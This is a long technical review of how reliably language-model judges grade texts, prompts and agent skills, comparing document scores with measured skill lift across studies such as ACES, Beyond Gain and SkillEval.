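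A newer version isn't necessarily more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared judges on four test sets by how often they matched reference verdicts, most of them from people, rather than by their average scores. Moving from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size raised accuracy on one set from 46 to 62 percent. Between successive releases of the MiniMax model, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points, which is small enough to be chance. The latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places.

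*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that different judge models gave to the same several hundred research proposals. GPT-5.5 scored them 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did, while Qwen 3.6 scored them 0.33 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 did.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. An average would hide this failure, and a repeat test might have missed it too, because the scores were bunched so tightly. The model still wrote specific reasons for each score, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same model graded code reviews normally.

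### Whether a constant bias matters for ranking

A constant bias does not affect how a judge ranks texts. If two drafts have true qualities q₁ and q₂, and the judge adds a bias b to both, the difference between their scores is (q₁ + b) − (q₂ + b) = q₁ − q₂, so the better draft still scores higher. This holds as long as the same version of the same judge grades both drafts and the bias is the same for each.

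If the biases are b₁ and b₂, the difference between the scores becomes (q₁ − q₂) + (b₁ − b₂), and the worse draft scores higher whenever b₂ − b₁ is larger than q₁ − q₂. Writing style can cause such a bias. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, rewrote 20 essays in informal language while trying to keep the content the same. The prompt told the judges to ignore style, but on a ten-point scale Llama 3.3 70B took off an average of 1.90 points and Qwen 2.5 72B took off 1.20. For phrasing typical of non-native speakers, the two models took off 1.35 and 0.90 points.

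With Llama's average penalty, an informal essay that deserves an 8 would score about 6.1, below a formal essay that deserves a 7. The sample is small, and the rewriting may have weakened some of the arguments. But the judges barely penalised the same changes in answers to mathematics and programming questions, so style seems to matter more when quality is open to interpretation. A skill written as casual notes might therefore score lower than a more polished but less useful one.

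Length has less consistent effects. Kucia and colleagues measured the correlation between essay length and score. On one collection of essays it was 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.71 for people, and on another it was 0.33 for the model and 0.18 for people. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer answers in any of their 21 judges. But in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges rating how relevant passages were to a search gave different scores to longer and shorter versions with the same meaning. Anyone who wants to know whether a judge rewards padding in skills would have to test it on skills.

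A new version of a model can change how proposals rank as well as how high they score. Gemma 4 gave weak proposals lower scores than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher scores, so no single correction could convert the old scores into the new. In the three pairs of open models that Zhang and Yang tested, the new version replaced 37 to 59 percent of the proposals that the old one had put in its top 30 percent. Some of this turnover was noise, but it was 12 to 35 percentage points higher than when the same version graded the proposals again.

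Sunkavalli's variances allow a rough estimate of how often a single judge would put two essays in the wrong order. The judges' responses to particular essays have a variance of 3,471, so a judge's score difference between two essays on the same topic would typically be off by about 83 points, the square root of twice that variance. If these errors follow a bell curve, a judge would reverse two essays whose quality differs by 50 points about 27 percent of the time, however many times it graded them. It would reverse two essays that differ by 200 points less than 1 percent of the time.

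## Whether a prompt can be graded without running it

An examiner can grade an essay by reading it, because the essay is the finished work. A prompt is a means to something else, and how good it is depends on what a model does with it. *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer* (2023) defines the goal of prompt design as finding the prompt p with the highest value of

Σ f(M(x; p), y)

Here M is the model, x is an input such as a customer's email, y is the correct answer for that input, and f scores the model's output against y. The sum runs over a set of task examples. Changing the model, the examples or the scoring rule can change which prompt scores highest. A judge that only reads the prompt gives it a single grade, and those grades can rank prompts correctly for every model only if the same prompts work best for all models.

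The same change to a prompt can help one model and hurt another. In *What Makes a Good Natural Language Prompt?*, Do, Dinh and colleagues (2025) added the word "Please" to a one-line instruction to answer step by step. On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 76.0 to 83.5 percent for a small Llama model and fell from 55.0 to 45.5 percent for a small Qwen model. A judge that rates one version above the other will therefore be wrong about one of the two models.

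The accuracies move in half-point steps, which suggests about 200 questions per test, so chance could explain part of each change. Do and colleagues also tried three other additions: a reminder to use prior knowledge, a request to check each step, and a promise of $100 for every correct step. But across all four additions and four tests, Llama improved in 10 of 16 cases, while OpenAI's o3-mini got worse in 14.

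### Familiar wording as a predictor

Two early studies, both of models that are now long out of date, looked for properties of a prompt's text that would predict its results. One such property is perplexity, which measures how surprising a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | the tokens before it))

A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

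In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022), Gonen, Iyer and colleagues expected prompts with low perplexity to work better, because similar wording appears more often in the training data. They wrote 4 to 13 prompts for each task, then used GPT-3 and machine translation to produce roughly a hundred or more paraphrases. They tested these on Bloom, a multilingual model, and on three sizes of Meta's OPT.

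Prompts that all looked sensible gave very different results. When the largest OPT model sorted news articles by topic, it was right 40.9 percent of the time with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2 percent with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" Prompts with lower perplexity, meaning their wording was more predictable to the model, tended to do better on this task. The rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.81. Across seven classification tasks and four models, 22 of the 28 correlations were negative, though many were weak.

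Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts by hand, changing one feature of the language at a time. They turned questions into orders or statements, changed the tense or the modal verb, and swapped words for synonyms. They tested five models on six datasets, with 500 examples from each. The table gives the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy for two models of the same size.

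| Dataset | Task | LLaMA 30B | OPT 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | Is a sentence from a film review positive? | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| IMDB | Is a film review positive? | −0.17 | −0.37 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | −0.02 | 0.22 |
| ARC-E | School science questions | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| RTE | Does one statement follow from another? | 0.15 | −0.28 |
| CB | Does one statement follow from another? | 0.46 | −0.59 |

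The correlation was positive in 15 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset and negative in the other 15. Prompt length, word frequency and ambiguity did not predict accuracy consistently either. Small changes in wording still affected accuracy. For example, replacing "must" with "might" lowered OPT 30B's accuracy on SST by 17 percentage points.

The two studies measured perplexity in nearly the same way, so their results probably conflict because their prompts differed. Gonen and colleagues' paraphrases differed in format as well as wording. In their translation tasks, prompts that put quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and worked better. Among the prompts with quotation marks, the correlation between perplexity and performance was weaker, between −0.28 and −0.38. Leidinger and colleagues made smaller edits that left most of the format unchanged, so there were fewer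 differences for perplexity to reflect.

Both studies tested OPT 30B on IMDB, but the correlation was 0.22 with Gonen and colleagues' prompts and −0.37 with Leidinger and colleagues'. So even for one model and one task, whether familiar wording helps depends on which prompts are compared.

The studies all show that good prompts transfer poorly. One of the models that Leidinger and colleagues tested did best on IMDB, with 97.6 percent accuracy, when given a prompt phrased as a statement: "This movie review makes people want to watch this movie." On SST, another set of film reviews, the same prompt did barely better than guessing. Gonen and colleagues found that the ten best prompts for Bloom and the ten best for the largest OPT model had 3.1 prompts in common on average. Random lists would have shared about 0.8, so some of what made a prompt good did carry over. The overlap was much greater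 for familiarity of wording, with the models sharing 7.1 of their ten least surprising prompts.

### How prompt optimizers keep score

A prompt optimizer is a program that produces many versions of a prompt and searches for the best one. Optimizers often have a model write the versions, but they usually run the versions to choose among them. In *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models* (2026), a model writes code as the prompt directs, runs it on a dataset, and puts the result in the required format. The software then compares the result with the known answer.

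*PMPO* (2025) describes a finer measure, which adds up how improbable the model finds each token of the correct answer:

loss = −Σ log P(y_i | earlier tokens of y, the input, the prompt)

Suppose the correct answer is a single token. If a new prompt raises that token's probability from 0.30 to 0.45, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.80. The prompt's score improves even if the model still assigns a higher probability to a wrong answer. The method requires a particular model and a set of correct answers, but the model doesn't have to write out a reply.

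Running every candidate prompt takes time and compute, so the developers of optimizers would have had good reason to use a judge's grade instead if it predicted performance well. Their decision to run the candidates is only indirect evidence against such grades, because optimizers mostly work on tasks with known answers. Someone writing a prompt for a new customer service assistant may have no such answers and may have to rely on a judge's opinion.

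A few test runs can also mislead. *Predicting Performance of Symbolic and Prompt Programs with Examples* (2026) treats a prompt and its model as one program and estimates its success rate from a handful of results. The estimate depends on which success rates are assumed likely before the test, and the study found that success rates are distributed very differently for prompts than for ordinary code. If every success rate is equally likely beforehand, a prompt that passes five tests out of five still has a 53 percent chance that its true success rate is below 90 percent (0.9⁶ = 0.53). After 20 passes out of 20, the chance is 11 percent.

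### Prompts as training data

Companies that train models collect requests from users, and some published prompt scores measure how useful those requests are for training. A request can be useful for training because current models handle it badly, so a high score of this kind doesn't mean that a prompt works well.

*Baichuan Alignment Technical Report* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scorer that the Chinese company Baichuan built for training requests. The team sorted requests into 20 categories and picked 30 at random from each as fixed reference points. Several language models then compared every other request with the 30 in its category on clarity, practicality, complexity and novelty, using a three-level verdict. Lin and colleagues combined the verdicts into a quality label for each request and trained a smaller model, Quality-7B, to predict these labels. Quality-7B scored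 200 test requests more accurately than GPT-4 did.

The comparisons provide the scale that a single grade lacks. Suppose a request beats 21 of its 30 reference requests, ties with 4 and loses to 5. If a tie counts as half a win, the request scores 23/30, or 0.77, so it ranks above roughly three quarters of the requests in its category. A judge's severity largely cancels out in these comparisons. However, the scale applies only within a category, so a 0.77 among coding requests need not be equivalent to a 0.77 among requests for poems.

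The prompt "Summarise this email in two sentences" would score low on complexity and novelty, although it may work perfectly. The comparison method could suit working prompts if the reference prompts had known success rates on the same task and model. The score would then estimate where a new prompt ranks among them.

To avoid relying on one model's answers, *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) averages the marks GPT-4 gave to four models' answers for each of 10,000 prompts. That average partly reflects how hard the request is, since a simple question will get good answers even if the user words it clumsily.

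### When a model does grade prompts

Do and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 969 prompts on 21 properties, including clarity, politeness and logical structure. To check the grades, three researchers agreed on marks for 50 of the prompts. When GPT-4o used a plain scale from 1 to 10, its agreement with the researchers was close to chance for 15 of the 21 properties (Cohen's kappa below 0.15). Agreement improved after Do and colleagues described how a prompt earns each additional mark and told GPT-4o to count only explicit instructions. Before that, it had given credit for things a prompt merely implied.

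Even perfect agreement would show only that GPT-4o and the researchers have the same idea of what makes a prompt good. Politeness is one of the 21 properties, so adding "Please" should raise a prompt's grade, but adding it lowered o3-mini's accuracy on all four tests.

Rubrics for prompts can also require judgements that the judge has no way to make. The rubric in *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) gives its highest marks to prompts "highly aligned with the model's capabilities" but doesn't name the model. Another of its scales gives lower numbers to prompts with less unnecessary material, so a perfectly concise prompt gets a 1 or 2, which the rubric labels "Poor". A judge that follows the label instead of the description would reverse the scale.

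Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing such grades directly in *Knowing How to Edit*. They generated 11,530 prompts for questions in law, science and reasoning, and ran each one ten times on Llama 3 8B. They then trained a classifier to predict whether a prompt would succeed more than half the time. Its eight inputs included a language model's ratings of the prompt's clarity, coherence and specificity.

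| Input to the classifier | Share of predictive weight |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the question, measured without a prompt | 30.9% |
| Consistency of the model's replies | 20.2% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 13.0% |
| How much the prompt changes the replies | 10.7% |
| Variety of the model's replies | 7.5% |
| Rated specificity | 6.8% |
| Rated clarity | 6.1% |
| Rated coherence | 4.9% |

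All three ratings had shares well below the 12.5 percent that an equal split would have given each, and Chen and colleagues dropped them from their system. The largest share went to the difficulty of the question, which doesn't depend on the quality of the prompt.

The shares of predictive weight may make the ratings look weaker than they are. The weight was divided between the ratings and measurements taken by running the model, one of which uses the correct answer. A halo effect would also spread the weight for the same information across the three ratings. The shares also don't show whether clearer prompts did better or worse. A correlation between each rating and accuracy would have been a more direct test.

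Chen and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B to read a question and a prompt and predict whether the prompt would succeed, without running it. The model was right 83.7 percent of the time on prompts held out of training, compared with 69 percent for an earlier method. A prompt's text can therefore help to predict its results, but this model had learned from about 92,000 runs, and an ordinary judge has no such training. The test questions apparently also appeared in training, so the model may have learned which ones were hard from how other prompts did on them.

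Their system also rewrote weak prompts, for example by removing conflicting instructions or specifying the format of the answer. Although it had learned only from Llama's results, the rewritten prompts improved GPT-4o's accuracy on all eight test sets, by about 5 percentage points on average. Each set had at most 100 questions, so the individual gains are uncertain, but improvement on all eight is unlikely to be luck. Some faults, such as contradictory instructions, probably hurt most models, and a judge can find them by reading the prompt. A low grade may therefore be more useful than a high one when the judge identifies such a fault.

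Judges are less likely to be right about features that merely look like good practice. In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026), 20 models wrote narratives from prompts at five levels of detail. Average quality rose from 3.70 with the vaguest prompts to 3.80 at the middle level, then fell to 3.64 with the most detailed. The differences are small, but a rubric that rewards more detail would have ranked the worst-performing level highest. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested short prompts for predicting events. Most made little difference, but telling models to use Bayesian reasoning, a respected method of updating beliefs with evidence, made every model less accurate.

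No published study appears to have had a model grade system prompts or repository instruction files by reading them, then compared the grades with measured performance. Researchers instead evaluate instruction files by running agents with them. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) gave four coding agents the same tasks with a file written by a developer, a file generated by a model, or no file, and counted how often the resulting code passed all its tests.

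Comparing grades with results may be harder for these files than for short prompts, because the files may have little effect on success. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran two agents 288 times on 17 tasks from three real software projects. Changing how the agents received the instruction files made no measurable difference to correctness, and the results rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. Most failures came from faulty code, not from a lack of information that a file could have supplied. A judge could correctly find such a file clear, accurate and complete, and the agent would still fail the same tasks. The evidence is more direct for agent skills, which researchers have both graded and tested.

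## Skill scores set against what agents did with the skills

Kevin and colleagues at NVIDIA built ACES (Agentic Continuous Evaluation of Skills), a system that scores a skill's text and measures how much the skill helps an agent. They scored 145 skills from company repositories and public catalogues, then had agents attempt tasks with and without some of them. Neither the scores from fixed rules nor a judge's grades predicted which skills helped most. The result, published in August 2026, is direct evidence against treating a skill's score as a measure of its usefulness, though the scores and the agents' results may both be noisy enough to hide a moderate relationship.

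### Two scores for the same document

The structural score comes from about fifty fixed rules. A skill starts with 100 points in each of four areas (correctness, discoverability, reliability and efficiency) and loses points for every fault. The total is a weighted average of the four. The 145 skills scored between 61 and 98, with a standard deviation of only 4.9, and 94.5 percent reached the pass mark of 70. Some rules barely distinguish between skills because nearly every skill breaks them. For example, 99.3 percent did not declare their tools in the file's header, and 97.9 percent had no section on limitations.

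The judge ran at temperature zero and gave each skill nine scores, each out of 10. If a skill came with scripts or reference files, the judge added a tenth score for whether the structural findings matched the material it was given. On this rubric, 86.2 percent of the skills passed at the same threshold.

The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.14. With 145 skills, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.30, so the scores may be unrelated. This is surprising because the judge could see the structural results when it graded. Kevin and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different aspects of quality. Some skills had all the right fields but vague instructions, while others had good content but an incomplete header. They also argue that the high pass rates show neither scale is degenerate. But when most skills pass with similar scores, small errors can reorder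 them, which also lowers the correlation.

The three judges whose severity differed by about 1.5 points were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small in-house model. Kevin and colleagues describe the ranking as "largely preserved" but report no correlation between the judges' scores, so it is unclear how many skills changed rank.

### The same tasks with and without a skill

ACES gives an agent each task twice, once with the skill available and once without it. The model, the scoring and any other skills in the workspace stay the same. Skill authors write the tasks or edit four that a model drafts. One draft names the skill, another describes the need without naming it, a third adds background, and the last is a request the skill should not handle.

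ACES scores both attempts from 0 to 1 on six metrics. Skill lift is the average difference:

lift = average over the six metrics of (score with the skill − score without it)

| Metric | How ACES scores it | Mean lift |
|---|---|---|
| Skill execution | Fixed checks that the agent read the skill, ran the expected script and kept to the right order | 0.33 |
| Behaviour | A judge checks each action on the author's list | 0.30 |
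| Efficiency | Fixed checks for irrelevant skills and wasted steps | 0.28 |
| Goal accuracy | A judge decides whether the agent achieved the goal | 0.22 |
| Accuracy | A judge answers five yes-or-no questions about the response | 0.14 |
| Security | Fixed checks for leaked secrets and dangerous commands | 0.02 |

The main analysis covers 947 pairs of attempts across 58 skills and four harnesses (the programs that connect a model to its tools). The average score was 0.746 with a skill and 0.533 without, a lift of 0.2134. The interval for the lift is 0.19 to 0.235, calculated by resampling whole skills because attempts with the same skill resemble one another. Lift was positive in 689 pairs, zero in 171 and negative in 87.

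The composite lift overstates the benefit of the skills because it partly rewards reading the skill, which an agent without the skill cannot do. The execution, behaviour and efficiency metrics account for about 70 percent of the lift. Kevin and colleagues therefore also report an outcome-only lift of 0.18, the average of the two accuracy metrics. Missing scores affect the composite lift less. In a later check of the records, counting every missing with-skill score as a failure lowered it from 0.215 to 0.184.

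One skill for a multi-step company workflow scored 82.8 on the rules and 75 from the judge, so it passed both. With one of the harnesses, the skill lowered accuracy by 0.07, goal accuracy by 0.17 and the behaviour score by 0.33. The record of the run showed that the skill lacked guidance on checking a pending operation and retrying it. Error handling is one of the judge's criteria, so a reader could in principle have caught the gap, but the overall grade was still a pass.

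### A correlation near zero

Kevin and colleagues had document scores for 62 of the skills in the live test. The rank correlation with composite lift was −0.027 for the judge's score (95 percent interval −0.27 to 0.22) and −0.018 for the structural score (−0.27 to 0.23). Only 58 skills had scored pairs, so the lift figures for at least four of the 62 must come from other records, but the researchers don't explain this. They also don't report a correlation with outcome-only lift, which is closer to what most users care about.

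At face value, someone who used these scores to choose between two skills would do no better than by tossing a coin. But random error in either measurement pulls a correlation towards zero. A correlation is the covariance of two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random error increases the standard deviations, but it adds nothing to the covariance as long as the errors in one measure are unrelated to the other. It follows that

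observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the lift)

Suppose the judge's scores have a reliability of 0.5 and lift has a reliability of 0.4. A perfect relationship would then appear as a correlation of about 0.45, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Dividing the upper end of the interval, 0.22, by 0.45 gives about 0.5, so the data could still fit a true correlation of that size. The table repeats the calculation for other reliabilities.

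| Reliability of the judge's score | Reliability of lift | Highest correlation that could appear | True correlations within the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | −0.32 to 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.57 | −0.49 to 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 | −0.61 to 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | −1.00 to 0.82 |

These ranges are approximate, because the formula strictly applies to ordinary correlations and not to ranks. The reliability of the judge's scores is also a guess, since Kevin and colleagues report no repeat gradings by the same judge. If different judges ranked the skills in much the same order, 0.8 may be a better estimate than 0.5, and noise would then explain less of the poor result. Noise explains even less for the structural score, because fixed rules give the same total every time and only noise in lift could have weakened that correlation. With a lift reliability of 0.4, the upper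 limit for the structural score is 0.37.

The corrected figures also overstate what a user would gain. Someone who grades a skill once has to act on that noisy grade, so the calculation should correct only for the noise in lift. Dividing 0.22 by the square root of 0.4 gives about 0.36. If scores and lift both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.36 means that the higher-scoring of two skills is the more helpful one about 62 percent of the time. That figure is for the optimistic end of the interval, and at the middle it is still about 50 percent.

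A narrow range of quality weakens correlations in a similar way. If scores correlated with lift at 0.5 across all skills, the correlation would be about 0.28 in a sample whose scores varied half as much. More than 80 percent of the skills in the collection passed both gates, so the study offers little evidence on whether the scores would identify truly bad ones. The weak correlation still matters to a company choosing among skills that have already passed review, because those skills fall within the same narrow range.

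Uneven testing adds more noise. Only 177 of the 232 possible combinations of skill and harness had scored pairs, and mean lift was 0.36 with OpenCode, 0.29 with Claude Code, 0.13 with Codex and 0.09 with Terminus-2. A skill tested mostly with OpenCode would look more helpful than the same skill tested mostly with Terminus-2. The judges were also dated, since Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025.

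### How steady lift is

ACES has two runs for 88 of its 201 combinations of skill and harness. The standard deviation of lift between the two runs had a median of 0.032 and a mean of 0.070, which correspond to differences in lift of about 0.05 and 0.10. Most combinations therefore varied little between runs compared with the average lift of 0.21, but some varied much more. Repeating the same tasks can't show whether a skill would help as much on different ones.

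Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of repetition in *Beyond Gain*. They wanted to find skills that a library could retire for a particular model because that model no longer needed them. For each skill, a model wrote a task that required the skill's content without revealing it. Qwen3.6-27B then attempted the task three times with the skill and three times without, and a judge marked the results against a list of requirements. For 124 skills, the researchers had scores on two different tasks, so they could calculate parallel-forms reliability, a measure of how well results agree between two tasks meant to test the same thing.

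Across tasks, the reliability of lift was only 0.15, compared with 0.41 for the model's score without the skill (0.36 on a second collection of tasks). Across repeated runs of one task, the reliability of lift was 0.80, close to the 0.90 for the score without the skill. Most of the uncertainty about a skill's lift therefore comes from the choice of task.

Lift is less steady than the scores behind it because subtraction removes much of what they have in common. If a skill covers an easy subject, an agent tends to do well on both tasks, with or without the skill. Write A and U for the scores with and without the skill on one task, and A′ and U′ for the scores on the other. The part of lift that persists from task to task is

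Cov(A, A′) + Cov(U, U′) − Cov(A, U′) − Cov(U, A′) = 0.044 + 0.046 − 0.043 − 0.036 = 0.011

Each score on its own carries about four times as much from one task to the next.

Averaging over more tasks raises reliability. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of an average over n tasks is n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r), where r is the reliability for one task. Four tasks would raise reliability from 0.15 to 0.41, and reaching 0.8 would take about 23 tasks. ACES had about three scored tasks per run, so the 0.4 in the noise calculation is a reasonable guess for its lift figures. That guess could be too low, because Wang and colleagues generated the second tasks in a later batch, and in a pilot with 40 skills, scores agreed less across batches than within one.

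Even if lift were perfectly steady, a lift of zero would be ambiguous, because it can mean that the agent succeeds without the skill or that it fails even with it. Wang and colleagues cite an evaluation of 49 software skills in which 39 did not improve the pass rate. For 24 of those, the agent passed every task with or without the skill. For the other 15, it failed some tasks, and its pass rate was the same with the skill as without it. A clear, accurate skill on a subject the model already knows deserves a good grade as a document, but its lift would be close to zero. ACES doesn't distinguish success without the skill from failure with it among its 171 pairs with no lift.

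### The same skill with different agents

A document score is a single number, but how much a skill helps depends on which agent uses it. Shaposhnikov, Gorinova and colleagues at Tessl, the company that runs the skill registry, measured this in *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026). They took about 500 skills from well-known organisations, had models write about 1,000 tasks for them, and tested 19 combinations of model and harness. On a 100-point scale, the gain from the skills ranged from 5.5 points for a small Nemotron model to 22.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the skills, Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Sonnet, but it gained only 7.1 points from them.

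Most of the gain came from following the skill's own conventions. The model that wrote each task also wrote two sets of requirements, one for completing the task and one for following the skill's instructions. For example, a skill for Hugging Face's command-line tool led to a requirement that every command use the new name, "hf", instead of the old one. An agent without the skill had no particular reason to use the new name. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours attempts with the skill.

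| Model | Following instructions, without → with | Completing the task, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.8 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 97.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 → 85.9 | 89.8 → 97.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.5 → 79.9 | 92.0 → 96.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.7 → 60.1 | 89.3 → 92.0 |

The stronger models completed most of the tasks without help, so a skill could do little to improve the outcome. A team that wants its agents to follow house rules might still value the gain in instruction following. The skills came from Tessl's registry, but the study doesn't directly test the review scores displayed there by comparing them with the skills' gains.

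How much a skill helps depends on the agent's setup as well as the model. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* tested Claude Opus 4.6 on SkillsBench, a public set of tasks with hand-written skills. The model passed 35.4 percent of the tasks without skills and 55.4 percent when told to load all the right ones. When it could choose which skills to load, it passed 51.2 percent, and when other skills were mixed in, 43.5 percent. The hand-written skills were the same throughout, but the gain fell from 20 percentage points to 8. A score based on one skill alone can't account for what else will be in the agent's workspace.

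### Judges also grade the live results

Model judges produce three of the six ACES metrics, so half of the composite lift depends on their grades. Kevin and colleagues have not measured how well different judges agree on the live results, or how well they agree with people. Shaposhnikov and colleagues used Sonnet 4.6 to grade every attempt, including its own, and checked some of the grades by hand.

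These judges have an easier job than a judge of documents because they can check a finished result against specific requirements and don't have to predict what an agent will do. If a judge is equally strict with both attempts, the strictness cancels out, as it does when one judge ranks two drafts. But a preference for the style or vocabulary that a skill encourages would still favor the attempt that used the skill. The Tessl judge also had the agents' logs, which probably showed which attempts had used a skill.

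Wang and colleagues ran the most thorough check. They had a second model regrade 444 attempts made without a skill, and its scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.89. Claude Opus 5.5 then reviewed 99 marks from skills near the retirement threshold. It found 9 percent of the full marks unsupported, counting only those where the evidence allowed a decision. The scores are accurate enough to compare large groups of attempts, but in a close case one wrong mark could erase a small gain.

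### Newer judges and other criteria

A stronger judge might predict lift better than the ones in ACES. Huang, Xu and colleagues tested this with GPT-5.4 in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026). They had five models write skills from records of agents' earlier attempts, then measured the skills' effect on six models in five kinds of task. In a quarter of the combinations, the model did worse with the skill than without it. They then gave GPT-5.4 pairs of skills written for the same model and kind of task, and asked it to pick the one that would work better.

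GPT-5.4 chose the more useful skill in 46.4 percent of 151 pairs, no better than guessing. Some pairs differed in measured lift by little more than half a percentage point, so chance may have decided which skill counted as the better one. But noise should matter least when the difference is large, and GPT-5.4 did worst on those pairs, choosing the more useful skill only 15.8 percent of the time when the gap was 5 points or more. Random errors would have pulled its accuracy towards 50 percent, so it was probably responding to something associated with poor results, at least in these pairs.

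Huang and colleagues compared two spreadsheet skills with very different results. The better one included a warning that some software doesn't calculate formulas an agent writes into a file, and an instruction to store the computed values instead. The weaker one contained general advice such as "resolve the contract before coding". Rewriting a skill as a numbered list, bullet points, a checklist or prose did not significantly change the results for any of the six models.

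They then had GPT-5.4 study the pairs to find what the more useful skills had in common. Three criteria held up: the skill describes how things go wrong, gives specific actions, and lists risky actions to avoid. With these criteria, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in 73.8 percent of the pairs. That figure is probably too high, because the criteria were tested on the same pairs they came from.

Huang and colleagues ran a fairer test by adding the three criteria to the instructions for models that write new skills. Results improved in all nine combinations they tried, by 1.55 percentage points on average. A general rubric covering clarity, completeness, tone and similar qualities lowered the average by 0.59 points. ACES's judge also scores clarity, completeness and tone, along with more practical criteria such as error handling. The near-zero correlation in ACES may therefore be due as much to the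 choice of criteria as to the limits of judging a skill by reading it.

Two other studies found that scores and results rose together. In *SkillCT*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised skills to raise their scores on a nine-part scale. The average score rose from 0.806 to 0.851, and two models' average success rate rose from 89.6 to 96.0 percent. The original scores varied little across 4,098 skills, with a standard deviation of 0.046, about the same size as the gain. Only three of the nine parts are scored purely from the text. In the full assessment, the other six come from trial runs and human ratings. The study also had no comparison group of skills revised without regard to the score, so any careful rewrite might have helped as much.

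*SkillAdam* (2026) compared two methods of improving skills. A GPT-5.5 judge graded each skill three times without knowing which method had produced it, and skills from the better-performing method also received the higher average grade, 3.88 against 3.30 out of 5. A judge whose average grades distinguish two methods may still fail to rank the skills that each method produces. The strongest result in favour of document scores comes from *SkillEval*, which reports correlations of about 0.78 with lift but doesn't use a judge.

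Judges may also do better when they can see the task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, GPT-5.4 could see the task when it rated the coverage of the skills that agents found. When the agents could find the hand-written skills, the average rating for each of three models was between 3.83 and 4.01 out of 5, and the models' pass rates were 5 to 12 percentage points higher than without skills. When the hand-written skills were removed, the average ratings fell to between 3.31 and 3.49. Claude's pass rate was then 3 points higher than without skills, and the other two models' pass rates were slightly lower. These are only six averages, and a registry that grades a skill before anyone uses it has no particular task to show the judge.

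## Skill scores that are repeatable by construction

*SkillEval*, published in August 2026, scores a skill by running the document through a language model and applying fixed arithmetic to the numbers the model computes internally, rather than asking a model to write a grade. The same document therefore always gets the same score.

### From pairs of documents to a score

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates at every layer. Earlier research found that some concepts correspond roughly to directions in the space of hidden states, so texts with more of a quality lie further along its direction. SkillEval looks for one such direction for each of six properties of a skill. It checks a seventh property, whether the file format is valid, with fixed rules alone.

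The researchers assembled 1,647 skill documents and paired good examples with weak ones, aiming for the two documents in each pair to differ in only one property. To weaken a skill's guidance on failures, for instance, they deleted its warnings and recovery advice and left the rest unchanged. They took other weak examples from public sources or had a model write them to order.

The model, Qwen3.5-9B, then reads both documents. SkillEval takes the hidden states from a middle layer and, for most properties, averages them over the relevant part of the text. Call the result h(d) for a document d. For pair j, the difference is

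Δ_j = h(good_j) − h(weak_j)

Weakening a skill can also change its length, and part of this difference could reflect that. SkillEval therefore estimates a direction u that tracks length, and subtracts the part of each difference that lies along it:

Δ′_j = Δ_j − (Δ_j · u) u

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The average of the adjusted differences, scaled to a length of 1, is the direction for the property:

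b = mean(Δ′) / ‖mean(Δ′)‖

A new skill's score is its position along this direction. A last step expresses that position in standard deviations (σ) from the average of the training skills (μ):

s(d) = h(d) · b

z(d) = (s(d) − μ) / σ

Suppose that each hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands and length did not affect the score. Three pairs differ by (4, 3), (2, 5) and (3, 4), so the average difference is (3, 4). Dividing it by its magnitude, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new skill with hidden state (5, 10) scores 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If the training skills average 9 with a standard deviation of 2, the new skill's final score is (11 − 9) / 2 = 1.0.

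That 1.0 means the skill is one standard deviation above the average of the training skills. It isn't tied to a written description, so its meaning depends on which skills the researchers collected.

### Telling good skills from weak ones

The researchers held back 518 documents, half good and half weak, to test the directions. They measured the results with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good document scores higher than a randomly chosen weak one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

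| Property | How the researchers weakened a skill | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clear occasions for use | Rewrote the description as a general summary | 1.00 |
| Description matches instructions | Swapped in the instructions of another skill | 0.91 |
| Technical detail | Replaced commands and values with general wording | 0.97 |
| Complete workflow | Removed, reordered or disconnected steps | 0.70 |
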